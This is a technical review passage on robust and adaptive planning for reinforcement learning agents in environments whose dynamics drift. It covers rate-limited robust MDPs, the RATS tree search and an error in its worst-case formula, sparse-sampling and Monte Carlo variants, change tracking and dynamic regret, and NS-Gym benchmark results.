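If another route guarantees a return of 3, the traveller should take the crossings when the limit is 0.01 but avoid them, by a narrow margin, when it is 0.02. A planner who assumes the model can change freely rejects the crossings in every row.

The ordinary robust Bellman equation can't compute the two middle rows. It assigns a single worst-case value to the second crossing, but that value depends on what the adversary did at the first. With a limit of 0.01, a rate of 0.08 at the first crossing limits the second to at most 0.03, so the worst-case value there is 8.2. A rate of 0.03 at the first crossing allows 0.08 at the second, which lowers the worst-case value to 5.2.

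Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, make the same point about a pendulum with uncertain mass and rod length. A planner that ignores the tie between steps prepares for a pendulum whose mass and length jump at every moment, although in reality they change slowly with wear. They collect the uncertain quantities in a parameter ψ that can move by at most L per step, and add it to the state:

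V(s, ψ) = maxₐ min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of ( r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P_{ψ+b}(s′ | s, a) V(s′, ψ + b) )

The adversary now chooses the change b, and the same set of changes is available at every step. This restores independence, so value iteration converges again. But the state space grows quickly. For example, three parameters with ten levels each multiply the number of states by 1,000. The agent also has to observe ψ. If it can't, no stationary policy based on the original state is guaranteed to be optimal, and value iteration may not converge.

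Limiting how fast the model can change doesn't always improve the guarantee. A fixed model satisfies every rate limit, and in a rectangular, convex set the worst fixed model already does as much harm as any changing one. If the model can start anywhere in such a set, the limit makes no difference. It helps when the planner knows roughly where the model starts, as with a fresh snapshot, or when the set links different states, as with the storm.

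Slow change can also make learning worthwhile again. If the prize can move at most once in every three visits, the agent that goes to the prize's last known position is guaranteed 2.73, which beats the coin toss. If the prize can move at every second visit, the guarantee is 2.17 and the coin toss is better. (Methods that track a changing model depend on this kind of persistence.)

Zouitine and colleagues tested rate-limited training on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain physical parameters. They scaled the results so that an ordinary agent scored 0 and a robust agent, trained against parameters that could jump at every step, scored 1. In tests with slowly drifting parameters, agents trained with the rate limit scored 2.9 on average without seeing the parameters and 3.07 when they could see them. Agents trained on randomly chosen parameters, with no adversary, scored 1.47. A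 trained adversary controlled the drift in these tests and may have missed the worst sequence of changes. When the parameters stayed fixed at their worst values, the rate-limited agents that couldn't see them scored 1.02, so training for slow drift brought no clear benefit over the robust agent there.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson's tree search avoids the larger state by dropping the constraint that links models at successive steps, so each future model can vary independently around the current snapshot.

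## Tree search against the worst possible drift

Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), looks ahead from the current state much as a chess program does, with the environment as the opponent. The agent knows the current model exactly, and it knows that each step can change the transition probabilities by at most Lₚ and the rewards by at most Lᵣ.

The limit on transitions uses Wasserstein distance, the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Suppose an action is certain to take the agent to position 0 on a line, and Lₚ = 1. One step of drift can shift all of that probability to position 1 or a tenth of it to position 10, but the action can't lead to position 10 with certainty until ten steps have passed. Total variation distance, which counts only the amount of probability moved, would be the same for a gust that carries a glider one metre off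 course and one that carries it a kilometre.

### How the search works

The search tree alternates between two kinds of node. At a decision node the agent picks an action, so the node takes the highest value among its children. At a chance node the adversary picks the model, so the node takes the lowest value that any allowed model can produce. For a chance node k steps ahead,

value(s, a, k) = min over p and R of [ R + γ Σₛ′ p(s′) · value(s′, k + 1) ]

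Here p can be any distribution within Wasserstein distance k · Lₚ of today's, and R any expected reward within k · (Lₚ + Lᵣ) of today's. One decision takes five steps:

1. Observe the current state and obtain the current snapshot.
2. Build the tree of all actions and possible next states down to a fixed depth.
3. Give each leaf its final value if the process has ended there, and an estimate otherwise.
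4. Work back to the root, taking minima at chance nodes and maxima at decision nodes.
5. Take the best first action, then start again from the new state with a new snapshot.

The first move carries no model uncertainty, because the ball around the snapshot has radius zero at k = 0. The ball widens with depth, so RATS ranks an early risk above the same risk taken later. Suppose two routes differ only in that one reaches a crossing immediately and the other reaches it after three steps. The failure rate is 0.02 today and can drift by 0.02 per step, and success is again worth 10 and failure −50. RATS values the early crossing at 8.8 and the late one, where the failure rate could have risen to 0.08, at 5.2. A snapshot planner would value both at 8.8.

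The maxima inside the tree also include the value of decisions the agent can still make later. The slide and the footpath lead to the same crossing, but only the footpath lets the traveller turn back, for a payoff of 5. If the drift limit is 0.03 per step, the failure rate can reach 0.11, which makes crossing worth 3.4. The slide is therefore worth 3.4, while the footpath is worth 4.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the extra effort, so RATS takes the footpath, unlike the snapshot planner.

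Replanning does not weaken the guarantee. After one real step, the new snapshot lies within Lₚ of the old one, so a ball of radius (k − 1)Lₚ around the new snapshot fits inside the old ball of radius kLₚ. Every model available to the adversary in the new tree was therefore available in the old tree, and the value of the state the agent has reached is at least as high in the new tree as in the old one. If every minimum is exact and the tree extends to the end of the problem, the agent's expected return is at least the value at the root, however the model drifts within its limits.

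### Tying every future model to today's snapshot

RATS ties each future model only to today's snapshot, not to the model before it. With a drift limit of 0.02, the adversary in the tree can set the failure rate to 0 after two steps and to 0.08 after three, a jump of four times the limit. Lecarpentier and Rachelson accept this because the exact problem is hard to solve.

Every real course of drift also satisfies the looser condition, so the relaxation may make the calculated worst case too low but can't make it too high.

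If the agent can reach each state at only one time, the adversary gains nothing from being able to jump. This is because the limits apply to each state and action separately, and a model can drift in a straight line from the snapshot to any point in its ball. At the crossing, for example, the failure rate can rise steadily through 0.04 and 0.06 to 0.08.

The relaxation matters when the same uncertain probability can affect the agent twice. Suppose a coin is fair today and its chance of heads can drift by up to 0.1 per step. The agent must bet on heads one step from now and on tails the step after, and loses 10 for each wrong bet. The real adversary can raise the expected loss from 10 to only 11, because the chance of heads can rise by at most 0.1 between the two bets. The adversary in RATS can set the chance of heads to 0.4 for the first bet and 0.7 for the second, which raises the expected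 loss to 13.

How much this matters in larger problems is unclear. In the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer asked for a comparison with a brute-force solution on small problems, but the final paper doesn't include one.

### The cost of looking ahead

The tree has at most (S · A)ᵈ leaves for S states, A actions and depth d. With 25 states and four actions, a tree of depth six could have 10¹² leaves. In a grid, the agent can reach only a few cells in one move, so the tree is much smaller. If each of four actions has three possible outcomes, there are about 3 million leaves at depth six and 62 billion at depth ten.

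The tree must include outcomes that drift could make possible, not just those already possible in the snapshot. If every move succeeds in the snapshot, a tree built only from its outcomes contains no failed moves, so the adversary cannot make failure more likely.

Building a tree takes exponential time, but a small problem doesn't need one. A node's value depends only on its state and depth, so a planner can calculate it once and reuse it wherever that pair recurs. For 25 states, four actions and six steps, that takes at most 600 minimisations. This method is robust value iteration with a radius that grows over time. A tree makes more sense when there are too many states to list but the agent can reach only a few of them soon.

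If the tree stops before the problem ends, the leaves need value estimates. In a tree of depth d, an error of δ at the leaves causes an error of at most γᵈδ at the root. With rewards between −1 and 1, setting every leaf to zero gives a root error of at most γᵈ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and depth six, this bound is 5.3, while values range from −10 to 10. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take a depth of 44.

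Lecarpentier and Rachelson suggest a better estimate of a leaf's value, obtained by simulating a fixed policy in today's snapshot and subtracting k(Lₚ + Lᵣ)/(1 − γ) for drift. As shown earlier, this deduction can be too small when neighbouring states have very different values. It also accounts only for drift up to the leaf, not after it. A leaf value of −1/(1 − γ), the lowest possible return, would always be safe, but with a shallow tree it would make the guarantee nearly useless.

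### An error in the worst-case formula

At each chance node, RATS needs the distribution in a Wasserstein ball that gives the lowest average value. Lecarpentier and Rachelson offer a formula for it. Let p₀ be today's distribution and let p_w put all the probability on the single worst next state. The formula mixes the two:

p = (1 − λ) p₀ + λ p_w

The weight λ is as large as the radius allows, up to 1. It equals min(1, kLₚ / W(p₀, p_w)), where W is the Wasserstein distance.

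This does not always give the worst case. Suppose three next states at positions 0, 1 and 10 have values 1, 0.1 and 0. All the probability starts at position 0, and the radius is 1. The worst state is ten units away, so λ = 0.1 and the formula gives an average value of 0.9. But the adversary could use the same amount of work to move all the probability to position 1, which gives 0.1. (This counterexample is a fresh calculation, not a published correction.)

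The formula doesn't account for the extra work needed to move probability to a distant worst state. Moving probability to position 1 lowers the value by 0.9 per unit of work, compared with 0.1 for position 10. Lecarpentier and Rachelson prove that moving towards p_w keeps the probabilities valid and lowers the value, but not that it lowers the value fastest. The reviewers missed this. One reported only a missing division sign in the proof, and another found no errors in any of the proofs.

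The formula also takes probability from the wrong states, since it reduces the probability of every next state in proportion. In the earlier example with next states worth 10, 5 and 0, moving a tenth of the probability from the best state to the worst lowered the average from 8 to 7. If those states are all one unit apart and the radius is 0.1, the formula gives about 7.1 instead. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) uses the correct rule for total variation distance, which moves probability from the best next states to the worst.

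The formula is exact when there are only two possible next states, so the crossing example is unaffected. In general, it can only overestimate the worst-case value, because the model it picks belongs to the ball and so can't have a value below the true minimum. The value at the root may therefore be higher than the agent can rely on, and the agent may choose the wrong action. In the three-state example, RATS would reject a guaranteed 0.5 for an action whose worst case is 0.1.

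The formula is easy to replace. For a ball of radius c and distances d(s, s′), the exact minimum is

max over κ ≥ 0 of [ Σₛ p₀(s) · minₛ′ ( V(s′) + κ d(s, s′) ) − κc ]

where κ acts as a price per unit of distance. The planner has to search over only one number. At κ = 0.5, the three-state example gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is the right answer. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, rely on such dual forms to keep the minimisation affordable inside a tree search.

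Another flaw in RATS is that it subtracts k(Lₚ + Lᵣ) from the reward of every action k steps ahead, even if rewards never drift. This favours plans that end early. As noted earlier, the deduction can also be too small. Adding each next state's reward to its value before minimising over p would solve both problems, and only Lᵣ would then need a separate deduction.

### The bridge experiment

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a grid where an agent starts between two goals, each across a bridge with holes beside it. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gives −1. The goal on the right is nearer, so it is worth slightly more with γ = 0.9. At first every move succeeds. Later, a sideways move on an affected bridge can slip in either of two wrong directions, and the chance of each grows to 45%.

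The snapshot planner, which replanned from the current snapshot before each move, always set off to the right. RATS, searching six steps ahead, always set off to the left. A third planner was given the true drift in advance and maximised expected return. The table gives mean returns and the 5% conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst 5% of outcomes.

| Bridge that becomes slippery | Measure | RATS | Snapshot planner | Planner that knew the drift |
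|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | mean | −0.026 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Left | 5% CVaR | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Both, equally | mean | −0.032 | −0.46 | −0.077 |
| Both, equally | 5% CVaR | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| Right | mean | 0.67 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Right | 5% CVaR | 0.095 | −0.90 | −0.033 |

The snapshot planner's average return was about 0.5 higher than that of RATS when drift did not harm its route, and 1.45 lower when it did. If these were the only two cases, RATS would have the higher average return whenever the probability of the harmful case was above about 26%. The lowest mean return across the three cases was −0.032 for RATS and −0.78 for the snapshot planner, and maximin planning is meant to improve this worst case.

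In the first two cases, the CVaR figures are less impressive than they look. With γ = 0.9, a fall on the second move gives −0.90 and a fall on the third gives −0.81. The worst outcomes for RATS were therefore still falls, just one move later. RATS avoided most of the bad outcomes only when the right bridge became slippery.

The sample was also small. The appendix lists 96 episodes per planner, so each CVaR averages at most about five episodes. The planner that knew the drift should have had the highest mean in every case, but another planner's mean was always slightly higher, by up to 0.045. Chance could easily produce differences of that size in so small a sample.

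The snapshot planner's worst outcomes averaged −0.90 in the first case, which doesn't fit the description of the experiment. If only the left bridge had become slippery, an agent that always went right would have received the same return every time. The planner must therefore sometimes have slipped on the right as well.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson set a very loose drift limit, Lₚ = 1. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, the adversary can move all the probability by two cells at the third move. This is enough to send the agent to the worst cell within reach with certainty, although the real chance of a slip never exceeded 90%. The faulty formula therefore probably had little effect on the results here. It gives the correct minimum once the adversary can move all the probability to the worst next cell, so only the second move could have been affected.

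The experiment clearly shows that the two planners can make opposite choices from the same snapshot, and that either can do better. It gives little evidence of how often RATS would do better elsewhere. Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers wanted comparisons with other methods for changing or adversarial environments, and one noted that the paper discussed leaf estimates at length without testing any.

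### Robust Sparse Sampling

RATS has to consider every possible next state. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Robust Sparse Sampling, which considers only a sample of next states. It addresses estimation error rather than drift. The agent has a simulator whose transition probabilities are off by at most ρ in total variation distance, and ρ does not grow with depth.

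Robust Sparse Sampling extends Sparse Sampling, which Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published in 2002. For each action in the current state, Sparse Sampling draws C next states from the simulator. It repeats this from each of those states down to depth H, then works back up by averaging over the samples and choosing the best action. Robust Sparse Sampling replaces the plain average with a worst-case average.

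To make that calculation easy, Shazman and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there is a fail state, which the agent can never leave and which pays nothing. The worst model then takes a share ρ of the probability from the best next states and sends it to the fail state. Suppose five samples have values 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and ρ = 0.2. The plain average is 6. The adversary removes the best fifth of the outcomes and replaces it with 0, which lowers the average to 4. In general, for sampled values V₁ to V_C, the worst-case average is

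max over η of [ (1 − ρ) η − (1/C) Σᵢ max(0, η − Vᵢ) ]

The best η is always one of the sampled values or an end of the allowed range, so the planner only has to sort the samples and check each one.

This formula also keeps the amount of computation independent of the number of states. A worst-case distribution over a million states has nearly a million unknown probabilities, but the formula has only one unknown, η. The number of samples needed to estimate an average depends on the range of the values and the accuracy required, not on the number of possible values, so the method can handle continuous states. The computation still grows exponentially with depth, as (A · C · log C)ᴴ for A actions, only slightly faster than for ordinary Sparse Sampling.

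Shazman and colleagues state that, for any tolerance ε, suitable choices of H and C bring the policy's worst-case value within ε of the best possible. With those choices, however, the last step of their proof only guarantees a bound of ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε when γ = 0.9. The proof also misses a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), because it treats the error in an action's estimated value as the total loss from choosing that action, although the agent can make a similar mistake at every step. More accurate estimates would repair the guarantee but would require a deeper tree and more samples.

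The guarantee was already impractical. With four actions, γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the published formulas require a depth of 22 and about 1.7 billion samples per action at every node. Much of that sample count comes from allowing η to be as high as 200, although no state can be worth more than 10. Limiting η to 10 would cut it by a factor of about 400, but it would still be several million.

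### Experiments with a wrong simulator

In practice, Shazman and colleagues used much smaller trees. Their first test was Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes, where the agent moved in the intended direction with probability 0.4 and slipped to each side with probability 0.3. The simulator was correct except next to holes, where it overstated the chance of moving as intended by ρ. Both planners looked three steps ahead with 50 samples per action. The table gives average discounted returns over 1,000 runs, with standard errors of about 0.01.

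| Model error ρ | Robust Sparse Sampling | Sparse Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

Sparse Sampling with the true model scored 0.249. At ρ = 0.1 the two planners perform about the same. From 0.2 upwards the robust planner is clearly better, although its lead varies between 0.028 and 0.048 and doesn't grow steadily with the error, as Shazman and colleagues suggest.

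The test favoured the robust planner, which had the location and size of the simulator's errors and used the worst-case average only where they occurred. Using it everywhere would have greatly reduced the weight on future rewards, because each use removes at least a fraction ρ of the value. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, this is like lowering the discount factor to 0.891, which shortens the effective planning horizon from 100 steps to about nine.

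In the second test, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. Random disturbances were much stronger in two narrow strips of track than the simulator assumed. At the lower noise levels, ordinary Sparse Sampling did better than the robust version despite using the wrong simulator. Its performance fell as the noise increased, while the robust planner's hardly changed and eventually became better. Sparse Sampling with the true noise model performed best at every noise level.

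The robust planner performed steadily because the total variation distance between the assumed and true noise barely changed, from about 0.96 at the lowest noise level tested to 0.98 at the highest. (The formula in the appendix has a stray factor of √2 and gives about 0.94 and 0.96.) With ρ that high, the adversary can turn nearly any move inside a strip into a failure, so the planner had much the same reason to stay out of the strips at every noise level, even when crossing them was a reasonable risk.

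### Searching only where it matters

Robust Sparse Sampling explores bad actions as thoroughly as good ones. With four actions and 50 samples per action, a tree of depth three has 8 million leaves, and one of depth 11 would have about 2 × 10²⁵. Massas and Indelman left the method out of their comparison at depth 11 because it was too slow.

Monte Carlo tree search saves computation by directing more of its simulations towards promising actions. Dam and colleagues published a robust version at a conference in July 2025, two months before Shazman and colleagues described theirs as the first online planner for robust MDPs with finite-sample guarantees. The expected error at the root of Dam and colleagues' version shrinks as 1/√n in the number of simulations n, the same rate as for ordinary tree search. The constant factor is unknown and may depend on the number of states.

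In the Frozen Lake test, with an assumed slip probability of 0.3 and a true one of 0.1, the ordinary planner reached the goal in 15% of runs. The robust planner succeeded in 18% with a total variation ball and 58% with a Wasserstein ball. But the Wasserstein version also beat the ordinary planner, 32% to 10%, when the assumed probability was correct. A planner that had fully solved the correct model should almost never lose by that much, so the ordinary planner was probably far from finding the best plan. Some of the robust planner's advantage may therefore not come from protection against model error.

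Massas and Indelman's planner, CAR-MCTS, tracks how much probability its sampled next states leave uncovered. Suppose the samples cover 90% of the probability, five steps remain, and each step pays between 0 and 1. The missing 10% then adds between 0 and 0.5 to the value. The planner uses these limits to compute upper and lower bounds on each action's worst-case value, which hold whichever states were sampled. It discards an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound, and stops when only one candidate for the first move remains.

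With a fixed number of simulations, its decision time stayed at 5 to 6 milliseconds as the number of states grew from 100 to over a million. Dam and colleagues' planner slowed from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds because its worst-case calculation runs over all states.

Unlike in RATS, neither planner's uncertainty set widens with depth, though a planner could give each level of the tree its own radius. In Massas and Indelman's experiments, the adversary also can't add new outcomes; it can only change the probabilities of those the nominal model allows. Every move in the bridge experiment was certain to succeed at the start, so an adversary with this restriction could change nothing there, however large the radius, and the planner would choose the same first move as the snapshot planner.

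## Tracking change instead of hedging against it

Worst-case tree search guards against errors in its model without trying to correct them. An agent can instead keep a single model, update it quickly from new observations, and plan as if the latest version were true. This is the strongest alternative to maximin planning when the environment drifts. A planner needs a wide uncertainty set mainly because its data are scarce or old. An agent with plenty of fresh data has little to hedge against, and it doesn't sacrifice return to guard against changes that don't happen.

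Suppose a firm sends one traveller a day along the short road and records whether the crossing held. Before each trip, it wants to know that day's failure rate, q.

### How much of the past to keep

The firm could use a sliding window, averaging over only the last W crossings. A short window gives a noisy estimate because it contains few crossings, while a long one gives a biased estimate because it includes crossings from when the rate was different. For example, suppose q has been rising by 0.0001 per crossing and is now 0.10.

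| Window W | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 260 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.051 |

With 1,000 crossings, the firm's estimate is on average 0.05, at which the two roads tie, although the short road is now worth only 4. With 50, the estimate is centred almost correctly but often far off. If q changes by d per crossing and v = q(1 − q), then

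squared error ≈ v/W + (dW/2)²

which is smallest at W = (2v/d²)^(1/3). If the drift is ten times faster, the best window is about 4.6 times shorter and the error roughly doubles. To choose W well, the firm needs an idea of how fast q drifts, which is also what a robust planner needs to choose its radius.

Forgetting is a smoother version of a window, in which each observation's weight shrinks by a constant factor whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.99, the average age of the observations and the noise in the estimate are the same as for a window of 199 crossings.

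In an MDP with changing transitions, a window can also produce a model that resembles none of the true ones. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two states and two actions in each. One action stays and the other moves to the other state, but the actions swap roles from time to time. An agent that happens to pick whichever action currently stays almost every time will estimate that both actions almost always stay. With a 400-step window, its model implies that leaving the first state takes about 101 steps on average, although one of the actions would always have done it in one step.

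Cheung and colleagues fix this by adding a margin to the set of models that fit the recent data, so that the set also includes models in which the agent can move easily. Their algorithm then plans with the most favourable model in the set. This is the opposite of maximin, and it makes the agent try actions it knows little about.

### Restarts and change detection

Besides windows and forgetting, *DARLING* (2026) lists methods that restart learning, either on a schedule based on how much change the designer expects or when a test detects a change.

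Scheduled restarts are simple but wasteful. They discard everything the agent has learned, and they happen at fixed times whether or not the current policy still works. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues point out both problems in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their variants keep part of what the agent learned, or restart when the policy stops fitting the environment. In their experiments, these variants cut the total loss by up to 91% compared with an algorithm that used scheduled, complete restarts.

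Change detection avoids unnecessary restarts but takes time. A standard approximation for the delay is the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. Suppose q jumps from 0.02 to a higher value, the firm accepts one false alarm per 10,000 crossings, and it already knows which new rate to look for. The loss is relative to taking the long road.

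| New failure rate | Crossings before detection | Loss per crossing | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 340 | 0.6 | 210 |
| 0.10 | 110 | 3 | 330 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 27 | 200 |

Medium-sized changes do the most harm because they are large enough to reduce performance but too small to detect quickly. According to *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026), guarantees for restart methods typically assume that every change is large enough to detect. The paper measures the loss from late and missed detections.

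Once the firm has switched to the long road, it can't learn that someone has repaired the crossing unless it sends a traveller to try it.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Ordinary regret compares an agent with the best single policy in hindsight. If the environment changes, no single policy may be good throughout, so researchers use dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for each round:

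dynamic regret = Σₜ [ fₜ* − fₜ(πₜ) ]

Here fₜ(π) is the expected reward of policy π in round t, fₜ* is the highest expected reward of any policy in that round, and πₜ is the policy the agent used. A round may be a whole episode, such as one trip. The variation budget Δ limits the total change over all T rounds. The change from one round to the next is at least the largest change in any policy's expected reward. A second measure, L, is the number of changes plus one.

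With the best window, the error grows with the cube root of the drift per round, Δ/T. The window formula therefore suggests that regret over T rounds is about T · (Δ/T)^(1/3), or Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3). *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves that no algorithm can achieve a better rate on every problem with repeated episodes.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, present an algorithm called MASTER whose dynamic regret has the order of

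min{ √(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T }

up to logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. For repeated episodes, MASTER needs to know neither L nor Δ. For a single unbroken run, it has to know either both of them or how long the agent may need to get from one state to another. It runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm for randomly scheduled periods of different lengths. The short runs are there to detect large changes and the long runs to detect small ones.

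Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment jumps nine times in 10,000 rounds, by 0.2 each time. Then L = 10 and Δ = 1.8, so the first expression is about 316 and the second about 665. A regret of 316 is an average loss of 0.03 per round. According to Wei and Luo, fixed windows, fixed forgetting rates and regular restarts achieve a regret of at best L^(1/3) T^(2/3), or about 1,000 here, even if the designer knows L. If the same total change is spread evenly over all the rounds, L is 10,000 and only the second expression, still about 665, is useful.

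These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, include them. For 10,000 rounds, MASTER's bound is at least 44 million by their formula, although no agent can lose more than 10,000. The bound is uninformative until T exceeds about 4 × 10¹⁴. They also prove that MASTER's tests for change can't trigger in runs shorter than 1.24 billion rounds, so in practice it restarts more or less at random. In their simulations of a simpler, single-state problem, methods based on standard change detection consistently did better than MASTER.

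Cheung and colleagues bound the regret for a single unbroken run by D(B + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4), again without constants and logarithms. B is the total variation in rewards and transitions, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the diameter, the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states hardest to connect. For ten states, four actions, B = 3 and a million steps, their recommended window is about 14,000 steps. With a diameter of 3, the bound is about 1.2 million, which is again more than the agent could lose. These theorems describe how regret scales, but an engineer can't use them to predict how much a particular agent will lose.

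If the environment keeps drifting at a constant rate, Δ grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret. The average loss per round then doesn't shrink to zero, but it can be small if the drift is slow. At a drift of one millionth per round, the cube-root rule puts it at about 0.01, ignoring constants. *Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs* (2021) calls problems with this linear growth unlearnable, which is too strong when the drift is slow.

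### Why a low total can include a catastrophe

Dynamic regret is a sum, so it doesn't show how losses are distributed across rounds. A total of 316 over 10,000 rounds could come from an agent that loses about 0.03 in every round, or from one that plays perfectly except in 316 rounds, where it gets the worst possible result. If the worst result is a crash, only the first agent is acceptable.

The theorems also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Cheung and colleagues require that at every time step the agent could get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. Theorems for problems with episodes assume that the agent gets a fresh start each episode. Neither kind of theorem covers a traveller who dies on the hundredth of 10,000 trips and loses the reward from the remaining 9,900. Optimistic exploration makes such an accident more likely, because an optimistic agent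 treats an untested crossing as safe until it has evidence otherwise.

Penalising bad outcomes in the objective makes tracking change much harder. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a lower bound on regret that contains the factor (e^(2|β|H/3) − 1)/|β|, where H is the length of an episode and |β| is how strongly the agent seeks or avoids risk. For |β| = 0.5, the factor is about eight times its risk-neutral value in episodes of ten steps and about 118 times in episodes of twenty.

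### Pessimistic only where the dynamics are unknown

*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in an algorithm, ADA-MCTS. It is a response to RATS, which receives a correct snapshot at every step and is pessimistic everywhere. In the paper's setting, the environment changes abruptly, and the agent learns that something has changed but not what.

The agent starts with its old model and trains a new one on data it collects after the change. The new model is a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty with a range of plausible weights instead of one set. The algorithm draws several sets of weights and compares their predictions. If the predictions for an action differ, the agent hasn't learned that part of the environment yet. The algorithm also estimates how random the environment itself is.

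Whenever the tree search needs a next state, it checks both quantities. If neither exceeds its value under the old model by more than a set threshold, the search samples the next state from the new model, as an ordinary planner would. Otherwise, it assumes the action leads to the worst next state the old model allows. As data accumulate, the search samples from the new model in more of the environment.

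The pessimistic mode is more extreme than maximin because it considers only the worst outcome, so it rejects the short road whenever the old model allows a failure. An agent that avoids the crossing gets no data from it, and will take the road only if the network can generalise from similar places.

Luo and colleagues tested ADA-MCTS on three small grids: a frozen lake with holes, a path along a cliff, and a version of the bridge problem with an extra hole. The probability of moving in the intended direction was 0.7 before the change and between 0.4 and 1 after it. ADA-MCTS earned more than RATS in 16 of 18 tests, even though RATS had the true new model. In about half of those 16 tests, the lead was small compared with the reported margins of error. The paper mentions only one exception, but its table shows two, both in grids where moves had become certain to succeed.

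Pessimism can hurt performance when conditions improve. When moves became certain to succeed but RATS still used the old model, it scored zero on all three grids, apparently because it kept avoiding slips that could no longer happen. ADA-MCTS scored 0.78 on the lake, 0.69 on the cliff and 0.18 on the bridge.

Another result makes the comparison harder to interpret. On the lake with a success probability of 0.4, ordinary tree search with the true model scored −0.88, against 0.43 for ADA-MCTS. An optimal plan for the true model would have scored at least as well as ADA-MCTS on average, so the ordinary search must have been far from finding one, even with 30,000 simulations per decision. RATS could look only three steps ahead because deeper trees took hours per decision.

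### The NS-Gym benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested planners for changing environments on their own problems. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of test environments so that results can be compared. They include grids, pole-balancing and similar control tasks, and simulated robots, with adjustable parameters such as gravity, mass or slipperiness. The designer chooses when and how these parameters change. The agent may be told nothing, told that something has changed, or also told by how much. It can get an up-to-date snapshot for planning, but it never sees future changes.

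Keplinger and colleagues compared six methods:

- ordinary Monte Carlo tree search
- AlphaZero, with a network trained on the original environment
- DDQN, a reinforcement learning method without tree search
- PAMCTS, which mixes the results of a tree search with those of an old policy
- ADA-MCTS
- RATS, again looking three steps ahead

The table shows average total rewards on three grids for planners that received the updated model. The number after each grid is the new probability of moving as intended.

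| Grid and change | RATS | Ordinary tree search | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Frozen lake, 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Frozen lake, gradual | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | 0.34 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Bridge, 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Bridge, gradual | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Cliff, 0.4 | −1,078 | −1,768 | −588 |
| Cliff, 0.8 | −246 | −847 | 63 |
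| Cliff, gradual | −933 | −847 | 78 |

RATS did best on the frozen lake in nearly every setting, while AlphaZero beat it at the cliff every time and on the bridge in most cases. The rules of the grids partly explain this. On the lake, falling into a hole ends the run, but there is no penalty for slow progress within the limit of 100 steps, so an agent loses almost nothing by being cautious. At the cliff, an agent loses a point for every step, and a fall takes away 100 points and sends it back to the start. An agent would score roughly −246 if it wandered for all 200 permitted steps and fell off in about half of its runs.

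Up-to-date information mattered most in the pole-balancing task, where the pole became heavier at every step. Ordinary tree search kept the pole up for an average of 149 steps without updates and 703 with them. The best version of PAMCTS with updates reached 1,392. This is good evidence for tracking, although Keplinger and colleagues didn't run RATS on this task. New snapshots didn't always help. On the gradually changing bridge, AlphaZero reached a goal in every run without updates but averaged 0.60 with them.

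NS-Gym also reversed much of the 2024 ranking. In tests with a single change and no notification, RATS beat ADA-MCTS in six of nine cases. On the frozen lake at 0.8, RATS scored 0.97 and ADA-MCTS scored 0.49. One likely reason is that ADA-MCTS now had only 100 simulations per decision on the lake and 3,000 on the other grids. The scoring also differed from the 2024 tests. Neither set of tests can show which method is better in general.

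### Newer work on tracking

Most of the theory covers problems with a limited number of states. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends it to continuous control, where the agent learns a model of a physical system that changes between episodes. Like the radius that grows with time, the paper's error bound has one term for limited data and one for drift, here the drift since the oldest data the agent still uses. To keep the drift term small, the algorithms either delete all stored data at regular intervals or keep only a sliding window of recent data.

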